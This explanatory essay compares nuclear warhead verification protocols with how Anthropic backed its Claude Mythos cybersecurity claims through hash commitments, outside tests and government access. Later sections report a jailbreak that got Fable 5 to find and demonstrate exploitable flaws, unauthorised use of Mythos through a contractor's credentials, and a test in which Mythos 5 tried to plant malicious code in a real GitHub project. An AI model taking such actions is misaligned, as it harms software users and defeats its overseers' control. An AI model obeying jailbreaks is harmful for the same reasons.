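For plutonium, the device would check that the material was present, had a mix of isotopes suited to a weapon, and met a minimum mass. It combined a gamma-ray measurement with a neutron measurement. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so the gamma rays show the proportions of the mix. Plutonium-240 also splits spontaneously and releases neutrons in small bursts, and the rate of the bursts gives the mass of plutonium-240.

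Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bursts indicate 180 g of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6 per cent of the plutonium. The container then holds 3 kg of plutonium. If the agreed minimum is 2 kg, a green light comes on, and the inspectors learn only that the container holds at least 2 kg.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides have agreed on the minimum thresholds, the owner knows exactly which deceptions will pass. In the example, an owner could put 2.1 kg in the container and keep the other 0.9 kg. A plain lump of the right plutonium would pass just as a warhead component would. That mattered less for the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to lock up bomb material, than it would for a treaty based on counting warheads.

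The three parties negotiated a model agreement, but it never came into use. Shea recalls that after elections in both countries, the new administrations decided to end the effort, "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists kept working on the plutonium device and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. In *Nuclear Disarmament*, Shea and Rockwood argue that the model agreement could still be the basis for a later one.

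### Why neither side trusts the box

An information barrier moves the secret from the warhead into a box of electronics, and each side has reason to suspect the box. The owner fears a hidden memory or transmitter that would pass the full measurements to the inspectors. The inspectors fear a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is in the container. Arms control specialists call the owner's check of the device certification and the inspectors' check authentication. (Proposals for monitoring AI chips face the same mutual distrust.)

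Authenticating the device is difficult because it will probably stay with the owner before an inspection, which gives the owner time to tamper with it. After the inspection, the owner has good reason not to let the inspectors take it apart, since it may still hold traces of the data.

Britain and Norway tried to ease this by designing a device together from 2007. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes, one built in each country. A germanium detector records gamma rays, software compares them with the declared material, and a green or red light shows the result. The device then deletes the data. It uses ordinary commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the owner to swap out any module and then examine the one removed. Afterwards, they could examine every module except the one that processed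 the data, which is also where tampering would be most effective.

The partners tested the prototypes in June 2009 in a mock dismantlement in Norway, and both worked. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, and Britain played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt-60, which no warhead design depends on. Inspectors handed over their phones and watches, wrote on numbered notepads that the hosts checked, and looked on while the hosts' staff took the measurements.

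A second exercise, held in 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, went less smoothly. Norway inspected, and the hosts had instructions to put security first. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made, so the Norwegians could not identify routes for removing material or judge whether the hosts could fool the detector. Even a perfect information barrier would not have resolved these problems, because the inspectors needed to know about the room and the container as well as the instrument.

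By 2015 the device had improved and could check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. The partners tested it in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and in 2014 on plutonium standards of known composition. Norway and the United Kingdom report that it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in the laboratory, but they had not settled how to interpret a green or red light when nobody could tell the inspectors what was in the container.

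### Proving a match without showing the object

Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak, a cryptographer then at Microsoft, looked for a measurement that would never record the secret. Their method, published in *Nature* in 2014, adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure for convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). Cryptographers normally use it for digital claims, more recently including claims about AI models.

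Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both cups hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. If each holds 30, she puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets, out of his sight. Bob chooses which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He already knew the total would be 100 if Alice was honest, so he learns nothing from the count about how many marbles each cup held. Because Bob chooses the pairing, Alice would risk being caught if she filled the buckets unequally to hide a difference between the cups.

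In the warhead version, the marbles are neutrons and the cups are a reference warhead and an object under test. A generator fires neutrons at each object, and detectors behind the object count the ones that get through. Some materials stop more neutrons than others, so the counts would normally form a picture of the object's inside.

The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid that are ready to boil. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so exposing a tube to the beam adds to any bubbles already there. The tubes have no electronics that either side could bug.

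Glaser, Barak and Goldston set out the procedure in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. The following example uses small numbers and one test object.

1. Inspectors pick the reference warhead at random from a site where warheads are deployed. It and the test object go into sealed containers, and both sides keep track of them.
2. The two sides agree on a target of 1,000 bubbles, the number a detector would collect with nothing in the beam.
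3. The inspectors announce the angle from which they want to view the objects and the positions where they want detectors.
4. The owner knows the design and can work out what each detector will collect. At one position, the expected count is 640. The owner therefore takes two detectors for that position and, in private, exposes them to neutrons until each holds 360 bubbles.
5. The inspectors choose which of the two goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the test object.
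6. The generator delivers the agreed dose to each object, and both sides count the bubbles.

A genuine object adds 640 bubbles to the 360 already there and brings the detector to 1,000. At a position where the warhead blocks more neutrons, the expected count might be 450 and the preload 550, which again makes 1,000. Every detector ends at the same total, so the picture is blank.

If the test object is a fake that lets 720 neutrons register at the first position, the total there is 1,080. Chance alone typically shifts a count of 1,000 by about 32 either way, and about one detector in ninety would be off by 80 or more by accident. One detector at 1,080 would therefore be suspicious but not conclusive, though deviations this large at many detectors would show that the object is a fake.

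The preload has to vary by chance too. If the owner preloaded exactly 360 bubbles every time, only the 640 from the beam would fluctuate, by about 25. An inspector who saw enough repeated totals could infer the secret count from this unusually small scatter. Preloading with a neutron source introduces the right amount of randomness.

### Why the owner cannot preload for a fake

An owner who knows that the fake will add 720 bubbles can prepare a detector with 280, so that it also ends at 1,000. But the owner would have difficulty getting that detector behind the fake and the honestly prepared one behind the reference warhead.

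| Preloads in the pair | Reference warhead (adds 640) | Fake (adds 720) |
|---|---|---|
| Both 360 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Both 280 | 920 | 1,000 |
| One of each, placed as the owner hopes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One of each, placed the other way round | 920 | 1,080 |

The owner's best plan for cheating is to prepare one of each, which works half the time. If the inspectors repeat the test with new detectors, the chance of cheating successfully five times in a row is 1 in 32. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, therefore put the inspectors' confidence at 95 per cent after five rounds.

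A cheating owner is less likely to escape detection in a larger batch. With ten objects, including the reference, the owner has at best a 1 in 10 chance that every detector set is paired with the object it was prepared for. If a mismatched test would still pass by accident 10 per cent of the time, the overall chance of escaping detection in one round is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent.

A failed test also exposes something the owner wants to hide. If the total is 1,080, the inspectors learn that the fake lets through 80 more neutrons than the real warhead at that position, and the full array would give them a map of the differences. The protocol therefore protects only an honest owner, which John Finney of University College London called a "nice twist" in Physics World because it gives the owner a further reason not to cheat.

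### Simulations and a row of metal cubes

The inventors first tested the idea in computer simulations of a British Test Object, an unclassified ball about 19 cm across that laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. It contains rings of non-nuclear materials such as polystyrene, steel and 7.75 kg of tungsten. In one simulation, the fake had lead rings instead of tungsten ones. The test was strict enough to reject 5 per cent of genuine objects at the first attempt. With a target of 1,000 bubbles, readings from 60 to 65 detectors kept the chance of missing the fake below 1 per cent. In the 2014 version, the inventors raised the target to 5,000 and tested a smaller change, removing 543 g of tungsten from part of the outer ring. Physics World reports that the method should detect missing tungsten as well as the lead substitution.

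Fast neutrons don't distinguish well between isotopes, so a fake with the right shape but the wrong grade of plutonium might pass. Glaser and Goldston proposed adding a second beam of slower neutrons. They simulated this on a bare plutonium ball, comparing a plutonium-239 content of 93.7 per cent with one of 81.2 per cent.

Sébastien Philippe, then a graduate student, led the first physical test, which Princeton University (2016) announced that September. His team used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead, arranging them in a pattern under an aluminium hood with a row of seven bubble detectors behind them. They exposed each arrangement ten times, which gave an effective target of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

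When the cubes matched the reference pattern, the totals varied around the target as expected by chance. A deviation at least as large would occur in about 47 per cent of tests with matching cubes. The team then tried four fakes. For the first three, they reversed the pattern from left to right, added a steel cube, and removed one. Each produced a deviation that was extremely unlikely to occur by chance. The fourth fake, which replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one, was harder to detect. A deviation at least as large as the one it produced would occur in about 1.3 per cent of tests with matching cubes, and the team suggested a stricter criterion or repeated testing for a difference that small.

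This experiment was good evidence that preloading works with real neutrons and detectors, but it was a very simple case, with one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. The detectors always carried the preload for the genuine pattern, so the experiment tested the measurement but not the inspectors' random choice.

### The first warhead, and other problems

The protocol shows that objects match a reference object, so it confirms that they are warheads only if the reference is a warhead. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that every object a state declares could pass if they were all identical empty containers. They saw no way around this dependence on the reference.

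Taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile helps, because a state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to fill them with dummies. But a state with many missiles might accept a few dummies if it expected to fool an inspection. Inspectors also need the same reference warhead at every later inspection, and must be sure each time that nobody has replaced it. An information barrier could check its plutonium first, but that would bring back the electronics the protocol was meant to avoid.

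Honest mistakes can also reveal secrets. If the generator failed to switch on, inspectors would find 360 bubbles in the detector from the example and could subtract that from 1,000 to get the secret count. A slightly misplaced warhead would produce revealing edges in an otherwise blank image. Errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many. Marleau and colleagues also expect inspectors to want to see the system reject a known fake before they trust it, but the system leaks information when it rejects an item.

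One remedy is to mix up the detectors before anyone counts them, so that the inspectors see the totals but not the positions. Another is to let the owner check the detectors first. Normally the inspectors couldn't trust the result after that, because the owner could alter a bad one. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors on film and leaving the film undeveloped while the owner checks the detectors in private. If the owner then releases the detectors, the inspectors can compare them with the photographs. This prevents tampering, but an owner who sees a bad result can still withhold the detectors and blame an accident.

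Inspections are also slower than digital proofs. A computer can repeat a short exchange many times in moments, whereas Marleau and colleagues estimate that a single warhead measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. Cryptographers usually design zero-knowledge proofs so that the verifier could have forged the record and therefore cannot use it to convince anyone else. But in arms control, both sides may want to convince allies and other treaty members who were not present.

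Researchers have looked for other ways to keep electronics out of the measurement. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, 2016) describes a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that examines both an object's shape and its isotopes. The method scrambles the result physically, without software, before the inspectors see it.

None of these methods can find a warhead that a state has hidden. Glaser and Goldston call that problem very important, but their protocol does not address it. No arms control treaty has used the protocol. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, counted deployed warheads without authenticating them. Fujimoto and Benz note that it expired in February 2026.

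## Claude Mythos Preview: claims published before the evidence

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it did not plan to release to the public. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Like the owner of a warhead, Anthropic wanted to convince outsiders of its claim without showing them the best evidence. Showing it would have endangered mainly other people, because the flaws were in programs that the public was still using.

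A software vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker can use to crash a program, steal data or take control of a computer. In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under Project Glasswing, eleven partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations would get access to the model to find and fix flaws.

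Its researchers published a technical account the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It describes a few flaws that the programs' maintainers had already fixed and omits details of the others, more than 99 per cent of the total, because no patch existed yet. This follows an old custom in the software industry, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and usually waits 90 days before publishing, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

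Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify. Maintainers saw the reports on their own programs, and security contractors paid by Anthropic saw a sample of the reports. The public saw a few worked examples, some totals and fifteen hash commitments.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string. Someone who publishes the string can reveal the file later, and anyone can then run the function on it to confirm that it is the file that was originally hashed.

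Suppose Alice notices a broken latch on a museum window on Monday. She wants to be able to prove later that she knew about it on Monday, without tipping off thieves. Her file contains one word, LATCH. She numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and starts from zero. For each letter, she multiplies the running total by 31, adds the letter's number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,009. The totals are 12, 373, 484, 881 and 76, so she pins 76 to a public noticeboard. The museum mends the latch on Friday and Alice reveals her word. Anyone can redo the calculation and get 76. If she had changed the word to CATCH, they would have got 529.

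This toy recipe is too weak for real use. About one word in a thousand gives 76, so Alice could post the number first and choose a convenient word afterwards. A thief could also run a dictionary through the recipe and make a shortlist. Anthropic used SHA-3, a public standard, in a version with about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷ possible outputs. Finding two files with the same output should take around 5 × 10³³ attempts, which is far beyond any computer. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the output either, and guessing a long report word for word is hopeless. (A short, predictable file would still be guessable, so people who commit to one usually add random characters.)

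The string doesn't include a date, so Alice's proof depends on people having seen it on the noticeboard on Monday. Anthropic's proof likewise depends on people having seen or copied its web page in April.

Opening a commitment proves that Anthropic had that exact file when it published the hash. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that readers couldn't rule out that the unopened files were empty. Opening a file doesn't prove that the flaw it describes is real or serious; somebody has to test that against the program. It also doesn't prove that the model found the flaw without human help. And Anthropic chose what to commit to, so fifteen excellent files would be very weak evidence about thousands of others.

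The hashes gave nothing away to attackers. The headings above them gave away a little, since they named the kinds of product affected.

### Which commitments Anthropic has opened

Seven of the fifteen files were written reports and eight were demonstration code, which is riskier to publish. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the file within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. For anything it had reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August. A flaw reported on 1 June could stay secret until 14 October. Only Anthropic and the recipients knew the reporting dates, so outsiders couldn't work out the deadline for a particular hash.

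In mid-July the post still showed all fifteen hashes, none replaced by a link. It is unclear whether Anthropic had published the file behind any of them by 20 August. Its later disclosures don't resolve this, because they use longer hashes of files in a different format and nothing connects them to the April set. Some concern similar software, such as cryptography libraries, but only publishing a file that reproduces an April hash would fulfil the promise.

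Anthropic has opened many commitments from a second, much larger set. It began a public ledger of hashes on 22 May, and its dashboard listed 7,349 of them as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). At first an entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings once it has reported the flaw, then names the program and publishes the hashed file when the waiting period ends. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the file contains a description of the flaw and its severity ratings at the time of hashing. It also contains a separate hash of the demonstration code, so Anthropic can publish the file while withholding the code.

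By November the dashboard linked these findings to more than 90 public entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard international list of known software flaws. These entries are better evidence that the flaws exist than the hashes are, because the people who maintain the affected program can challenge an entry. The flaws ranged in severity from low to critical.

The ledger is weaker evidence on dates. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash, so outsiders can rely only on the date the hash appeared publicly. In June, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found ten entries still unopened after the 90-day mark and 168 more due within a month (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity, 2026). He also found the policy hard to interpret because it allowed a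 wait after a patch, a 14-day extension and broader exceptions. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by early September, so even its "public reveal" dates were unreliable.

### Were the flaws real and serious?

Anthropic's best evidence in April on the unpatched flaws came from its contractors, who had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of the reports and were within one level in 98 per cent. In November Anthropic reported a similar result from a larger sample, with outside firms matching the model's rating exactly in 88.0 per cent of 1,868 cases.

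That figure is less impressive than it looks. The firms rated 65 per cent of those flaws "high", so marking every report "high" without reading it would have matched their ratings 65 per cent of the time. The firms agreed least often with the model's "critical" ratings, accepting 170 of 302. The comparison also covers only flaws that Anthropic had entered in the ledger, which presumably leaves out most of the reports that reviewers had rejected.

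Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update of 22 May, reports that reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source programs (programs whose code anyone can read) that the model rated high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent were high or critical. Among the ledger entries that both the model and the maintainers had rated by September, Garrity found that the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the difference to rules specific to each project, which maintainers apply but the model can't see.

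The totals grew quickly, and patches lagged far behind.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 (high and critical only) | 629 |

Anthropic blames the gap on a shortage of people to check reports and write patches, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. That explanation is believable, and an unpatched flaw can still be real. But more than 3,000 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check, so the total includes an unknown number of mistakes.

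The claim of thousands of real flaws has held up, with outside firms confirming 6,009 of the 6,376 they had examined by November. The claim about severity has weaker support. Anthropic's May estimate of nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code assumed that the unchecked reports were as reliable as the checked ones, although reviewers had started with the flaws that looked most serious. The roughly 50 partners had also found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws in their own software, by their own count. The November figures cover everything that any Claude model had found since November 2025, so they can't show how many flaws Mythos Preview had found by 7 April.

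Garrity complained that the numbers didn't reconcile. In September the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. The ledger also had more withdrawn entries (245) than fixed ones, so he doubted the claim that over 90 per cent of the reviewed findings were real. That inference is shaky because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the file and needs a new hash, and its count of real flaws includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. But he was right about the bookkeeping. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings.

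### The case against the announcement

The security community objected less to Anthropic keeping flaws secret than to the large claims it made while doing so. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, described the restricted release as largely the responsible disclosure that researchers had long urged. But two months later, the blog's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust it. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the consultant Davi Ottenheimer complained that the model's 244-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, gave no count of the flaws and no false-positive rate.

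In *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing*, a briefing for company boards that June, Ottenheimer (2026) went further, arguing that Anthropic was in effect judging its own work and had commercial reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic had filed to go public a week earlier, it charged about five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its best public model, and several of the companies vouching for Mythos Preview were its investors.

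Anthropic clearly stood to gain from the announcement, which is a reason to look for other evidence. But an honest company that knew of unpatched flaws would probably be just as secretive. Some of the secrecy also wasn't Anthropic's choice, according to its spokeswoman, who said that partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew reported in May that the company had since loosened those agreements.

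The critics' best evidence came from people who tried to get the same results with other models. Ottenheimer lists several attempts:

- The security company AISLE gave eight freely downloadable models a flaw that Anthropic had featured, in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight detected it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, roughly a short word).
- Another company, Vidoc, detected the same flaw with an older Anthropic model and one from OpenAI.
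- Niels Provos, who in 1998 wrote the faulty OpenBSD code that Anthropic had featured, found his own mistake using cheaper models. His software also turned up new flaws.

Ottenheimer added that another copy of the FreeBSD code had been fixed in 2007, so Mythos Preview might have learned the fix from its training data. This is a good objection to Anthropic's argument that a previously unknown flaw couldn't have been in the training data, though it applies to one flaw among thousands.

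In most of these attempts, Anthropic had already named the flaw, so testers knew which program to examine and what a correct answer looked like, whereas the original search had to cover a great deal of sound code. The new flaws Provos found are stronger evidence, because nobody had pointed his software towards them. They support his view that the software organising the search matters more than having the most advanced model.

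Anthropic replied in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that its main concern had been the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find them. The April post supports this, since it advised defenders to use existing public models because they were already very good at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them. The reply is still a partial concession, because the number that made the headlines was a count of flaws found.

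The evidence on exploits is stronger, and outsiders could examine more of it. ExploitBench, a test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, uses 41 old flaws in a browser component. The model receives a flaw and its patch and has to build an attack, which a program scores. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases. Only one other model gained full control in any, and it did so in two. ExploitGym, a second academic test, has 898 old flaws. With some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Anthropic's previous leading model 15 times.

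Anthropic ran its own models in both tests because few others could, though the ExploitBench researchers checked the transcripts. Outside evaluators also found improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a step up over earlier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, pooled about fifteen cybersecurity tests and concluded that the model was a major advance in building exploits.

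The flaws in ExploitBench and ExploitGym already have patches, so a developer can publish its results without exposing anyone's software to attack. But the model's training data may have included descriptions of those flaws. Testing on new flaws avoids that problem, though the developer then has to keep the evidence secret until somebody fixes them.

Outsiders can now rely less on Anthropic's own tests of such models. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it was adding the successor model to its security product. On 6 October, it opened its most capable models, in three tiers of access, to security professionals who pass its checks. These professionals can test the newer models themselves, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

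## Which governments may test Mythos

Anthropic also chose which governments could test the model, until the American government stepped in that June. Britain tested the early versions but apparently not a newer one, while the European Union (EU) waited five months for any access. Officials in both places complained that governments can't judge the model's risks without testing it. But each new tester adds another place from which the model can leak.

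### Britain tests first

Britain's AI Security Institute published its assessment of Mythos Preview within a week of the April announcement. The assessment included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

A harder test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. The AI Security Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office computers before reaching that equipment,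 so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial machinery.

The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. The institute could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended networks, because the simulations had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Scores were still rising when the institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, so they probably understate what an attacker willing to use more tokens could achieve.

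A month later, the institute tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The gain on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally capable models could show a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no model had solved it before. A government relying on the April results would have had outdated information by mid-May.

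These tests gave the public independent evidence about claims that Anthropic had mostly asked people to take on trust. They revealed very little that attackers could use, because the networks were simulated and the institute published scores instead of methods.

### Europe asks for access

Most other European governments had only the British results to rely on. POLITICO asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. Those talks had given the BSI some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

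The Decoder mainly blames a shortage of technical staff at EU level. Britain's institute had £100 million in public money and more than 100 technical staff, and had already tested at least 16 models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, had more than 125 staff in total but struggled to recruit because of rigid pay scales and slow hiring. These differences are a plausible reason for a developer to go to the British first, but a less convincing reason to refuse the BSI, a large technical agency.

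Laura Caroli, who worked on the drafting of the EU's AI Act, told POLITICO that the Act would bind Anthropic if it put Mythos on the European market, which it hadn't done. The Commission's guidelines make this less clear-cut, because they count even internal use of a model as putting it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there.

OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for the company, said it had begun contacting member states too, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but had not yet discussed terms. But when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question, according to The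 Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. He was also vague about how the Commission would protect a model once it had access.

Pressure on Anthropic grew during the month as thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. After meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, it offered ENISA access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing.

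The offer did not give ENISA immediate access. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. An EU source told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the priority was now to agree on a framework for secure access. So both sides accepted that a badly protected tester would be a danger, but they then argued for months about the type and scope of ENISA's access.

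### The contractor's login

Outsiders had already gained access to Mythos through a tester. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials.

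The evidence that this happened is fairly good. Bloomberg's source was a single unnamed person, but SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor. It said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

The reports don't show that anyone copied the weights. A person with a borrowed login can query a model, but the model stays on the operator's computers and the operator can cancel the login. The claim that the group avoided cybersecurity work came from Bloomberg's source, so it deserves less confidence than the report that the group had access.

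The episode bears on government access even though no government agency was involved. The group apparently kept using the model for two weeks before the story appeared, which suggests that approving an organisation does little to control who uses the model. A government tester would need its own checks on staff and accounts, and Anthropic would need to notice when somebody got around them.

### The American order

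On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order probably included employees because American export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) says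 that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than chips.

The government said it was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. If Fable 5's safeguards failed, anyone with an account might get the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

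Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak gave access to no unusual capabilities. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result, but it named the models, including some from other companies, and the government has not published a rebuttal. On the public evidence, the jailbreak was a weak reason for shutting down a product worldwide.

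There were better reasons for concern about Mythos 5. An American official said that a Mythos model had found weaknesses in classified government systems, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). A government has good reason to fix such weaknesses before a hostile intelligence service gets the same tool. Semafor reported that the White House also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to TechYes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026). Such access would be the strongest reason for concern, but no public evidence supports the claim, and nothing connects the forum users in April to China.

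Nationality was a poor way to deal with any of these fears. The order would not have stopped an American criminal with a jailbreak, and a foreign spy could use an American's account. The order also blocked Britain's institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The Commission said security was a shared challenge and such measures should not discriminate against partners.

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the US government approved its return to a group that runs and defends critical infrastructure. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that the group had more than 100 members. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also promised American agencies more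 early access to important new models and their safeguards.

Foreign partners still had to wait, because Anthropic was consulting the government about when to restore their access. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, as Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Washington could therefore influence access to a model without issuing a formal order, and an informal request is harder for an ally to see or challenge.

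By July the British were testing Mythos 5. The testing was itself dangerous. During one of the institute's exercises, the model tried to put malicious code into a real project on GitHub, as Kumari recounts in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

### Europe's legal power to test

The EU has been able to insist on access since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office is investigating a serious risk across the EU. The office can evaluate the model itself or use independent experts, and it can ask for access through the developer's normal interface or by other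 technical means, including the source code.

If the office finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the power to fine applied from 2 August, although the EU had postponed other parts of the Act.

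ENISA's access came from Anthropic's voluntary offer in May, although some coverage credited Article 55. That article sets out what developers must do, such as testing their models and reporting serious incidents, while the power to inspect belongs to the Commission. The threat of a formal demand may have helped, but The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that the Commission hasn't said whether pressure made any difference.

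The Commission began in August by sending developers requests for information about their security practices. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said the requests covered how the companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored those models after release. The companies replied, and in early November the AI Office was still analysing the answers.

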